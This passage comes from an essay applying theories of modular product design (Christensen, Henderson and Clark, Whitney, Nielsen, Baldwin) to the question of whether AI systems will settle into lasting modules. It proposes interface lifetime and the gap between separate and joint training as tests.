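Clayton Christensen, another Harvard professor, thought that how far a product should be divided into modules depends on what customers want. While a product falls short of their needs, companies compete on performance. A company that designs all the parts together can tune them to each other and beat rivals that must keep to a standard interface. Once the product is more than good enough, customers stop paying for extra performance and start caring about price, convenience and choice. Someone whose word processor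 already responds instantly gains nothing from a CPU tuned to match the memory, and may prefer a cheaper computer made of standard parts.

For Christensen, time matters only because performance tends to catch up with demand. The shift toward modules can reverse if customers start to need more. *Systems Architectures and Innovation* (Miraglia, 2014) draws on work by Christensen and two colleagues to describe designs that move in both directions between modular and integrated.

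Engineering research supports the first half of this. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, found that designers tend to integrate parts when a product has to be light, compact or use little power. A standard connector adds weight, and a part that does two jobs saves space. Weight, space and power are limits that all the parts share, like the weight limit that Brooks's imaginary aircraft builders forgot.

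Some products may never become modular, even as their field matures. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that physics often prevents designers from choosing their modules freely. The parts of a computer chip exchange signals that carry very little power, so they need not affect each other much except through those signals. The parts of an engine also pass heat, force and vibration to each other. Engineers have built engines for much longer than chips, but an engine's parts are still less independent than a chip's.

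System/360 fits Christensen's account less well. Computers in the 1960s were slow and expensive, and IBM's customers had uses for faster ones. They accepted a standard design because they wanted to keep their software. Christensen's supporters could answer that compatibility was the kind of performance that had fallen short, but if "performance" can mean whatever customers lack, the theory can explain any outcome. To test it, someone would have to measure what customers will pay for further improvement before looking at how the product is built.

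Voice agents are a promising example of modules coming as a field matures. Speech recognisers make few mistakes with clear speech, so many customers would gain little from a better one, and developers combine recognisers, language models and synthetic voices from different suppliers. Driving also fits the idea. Mistakes there still have very serious consequences, and Tesla and Waymo have moved towards training across the boundaries between formerly separate modules. But the modules that returned in voice agents are complete networks, and recognisers didn't go back to having separate components for speech sounds and pronunciation.

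### When the links change

A mature division into modules can make a company bad at noticing a better division. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) distinguished innovations that improve a product's parts from those that change how the parts work together. Their main evidence, as described by Lenfle and Baldwin, comes from companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon.

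Kasper led the market with machines that pressed a patterned mask against the silicon. Canon then introduced a machine that held the mask slightly above the silicon. Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. They recognized the parts and judged them by the standards they had developed for Kasper's machines, so they missed the improvement in how the parts worked together. Kasper eventually left the market, and Canon later lost out to Nikon in much the same way.

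Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry settles on a design, companies organise themselves around its parts. Engineers keep learning about the parts but stop considering other ways to connect them. On The Innovation Show, Clark gives the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car from a company used to making large ones. Its engineers had decades of unwritten knowledge about fitting parts into a large engine compartment. That knowledge no longer applied, and the Vega shook itself apart on the test track.

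Colfer and Baldwin's review suggests that most firms' products match the structure of their organisation, as Conway expected. But they also found that a partial match was often profitable and that a very strict one could do harm. For instance, two companies that trust each other can work closely on a single module.

In Henderson and Clark's pattern, a change in the links between parts endangers established companies. End-to-end training made such a change in speech and translation, yet Google, which had one of the leading phrase-based translation systems, replaced that system with a neural network itself. Lenfle and Baldwin also doubt that the pattern is universal. Builders have used the same windows, doors and floors for centuries, and architects still find new ways to combine them.

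The history does, however, weaken the inference that if an industry has used the same modules for twenty years, they must be the best available. Its companies may have stopped looking for others.

### Modules that people work to keep

Nielsen (2009), in *Conscious modularity and scaling open collaboration*, argues that open-source programmers work very hard to make their projects modular. He is replying to sceptics who say that huge groups of strangers can write programs together, but not do science together, because software divides naturally into parts.

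The web server Apache began with code from an American supercomputing centre. The volunteers who took it over soon found it too tangled for people in different places to work on, so they redesigned the whole program. Linux had crises in 1998 and 2002 because its founder, Linus Torvalds, could not keep up with the contributions. Its developers reorganised the project both times, and in 2002 they adopted a new system for managing code, partly to make modular development easier.

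In *The Architecture of Participation*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) show with a theoretical model that making code modular gives programmers more reason to join a project and less reason to let others do all the work. Each can contribute one part and get the others' parts in return.

If Nielsen is right, people create and maintain modules when they have a strong enough reason to, and a field can mature without any. He concludes that scientists could make their own work more modular in the same way. This is harder in AI. Apache's volunteers could read every line of code they wanted to separate, but nobody wrote the connections inside a trained network, so a laboratory can't separate them into modules by editing. It has to influence training instead, as the FlexOlmo, BAR and EMO projects did. These are deliberate efforts of the kind Nielsen describes, and most are less than two years old, so their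 present weaknesses are poor evidence of what ten years of such work might achieve.

### What each position predicts

These theories help turn the three positions on dividing general AI into predictions. Two measurements would be particularly useful. One is the lifetime of an interface, which is how long people can keep replacing the trained parts on either side without retraining those on the other. The other is the joint-training gap, which is how much better a system performs when its makers train all the parts together rather than separately, with the same data and amount of computation.

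| Position | Lifetime of interfaces | Joint-training gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good division exists but nobody has found it | Longer each decade | Nearly disappears once someone finds the division | Understanding improves for decades, but interfaces last no longer |
| Known divisions cost too much performance for now | Short while performance matters most, long once it is ample | Remains, but customers stop caring | Companies keep merging parts in products that already exceed what customers need |
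| The parts depend on each other too heavily | Short, because people keep gaining by training across boundaries | Grows as systems combine more abilities | Separately trained parts match joint training for years across a wide range of tasks |

The gap between separate and joint training should distinguish the positions best, because each makes a different prediction about it. In the BAR and FlexOlmo experiments, separate training came within a few points of joint training, but those experiments used small models and a handful of subjects, and mostly tested one subject at a time. The third position predicts that the gap will be largest on tasks that need several abilities at once, such as a mathematics problem in Danish that refers to a diagram. A laboratory could test this now by training the same experts separately and together, then comparing the two systems on tasks that need one, two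 or three of those experts.

How long interfaces have lasted gives less support to the first position. Some have lasted a long time, including text, the rules for mathematical operations in a network, and the use of probabilities to combine a speech model with a language model. In each case, people settled what the interface meant before anyone trained the parts. Interfaces made of learned numbers, such as an encoder's output or an anchor's internal layers, usually last only until someone releases a better encoder or anchor.

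A single clean division of a general system would refute the third position, but no number of failed attempts would refute the first, because the next one might work. Supporters of the first position should therefore say how long they would keep looking for such a division.

### A new division for each method

Under all three positions, the field either finds lasting modules or never does. A fourth possibility is that the field matures and finds good modules, but a new method later makes them obsolete and the process starts again with different ones.

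In the 1980s, William Abernathy, Kim Clark and Alan Kantrow described something similar in the car industry. As Lenfle and Baldwin explain, the three thought that an industry gradually settles its big design questions, such as what kind of engine to use, and then competes on smaller ones. But a new technology or a change in demand can reopen the big questions, however old the industry is. They called this "de-maturity".

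AI's history fits this pattern quite well. In the 1970s, each module covered a kind of expertise, such as grammar. End-to-end training removed many of those boundaries, and engineers came to share mathematical operations instead. Now developers also connect finished models and tools. A speech recogniser, which took a whole research programme to build in 1976, is now one component of a voice agent. Baldwin says on The Innovation Show that AI agents are modules, and that companies will have to map the tasks and handovers in their own work before they can connect these agents.

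On this view, an interface's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last. Interfaces should become more stable while a method stays in use, then fail together when the method changes. Shazeer's reason for training each model from scratch, that the field is still moving quickly, would apply again after every such change. Under the first position, a good division into modules should survive a new method because it would reflect the structure of intelligence rather than that of the method.

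The fourth possibility is almost too easy to fit to the past, since someone can always find a new level at which a system has parts. It becomes testable only if its supporters say in advance which boundaries the next method will remove. Tools are a poor test because some will stay separate however AI develops. A bank, for example, will keep its account records separate from any language model because it is legally responsible for them. The boundary between a speech recogniser and a language model is a better test. Companies can already remove it by using a direct speech model, but they also have good reasons to keep it, including a choice of suppliers and a transcript they can check. If most companies still use separate recognisers after direct models become clearly better at acting on speech, that would count against the fourth possibility and in favour of Christensen's view.
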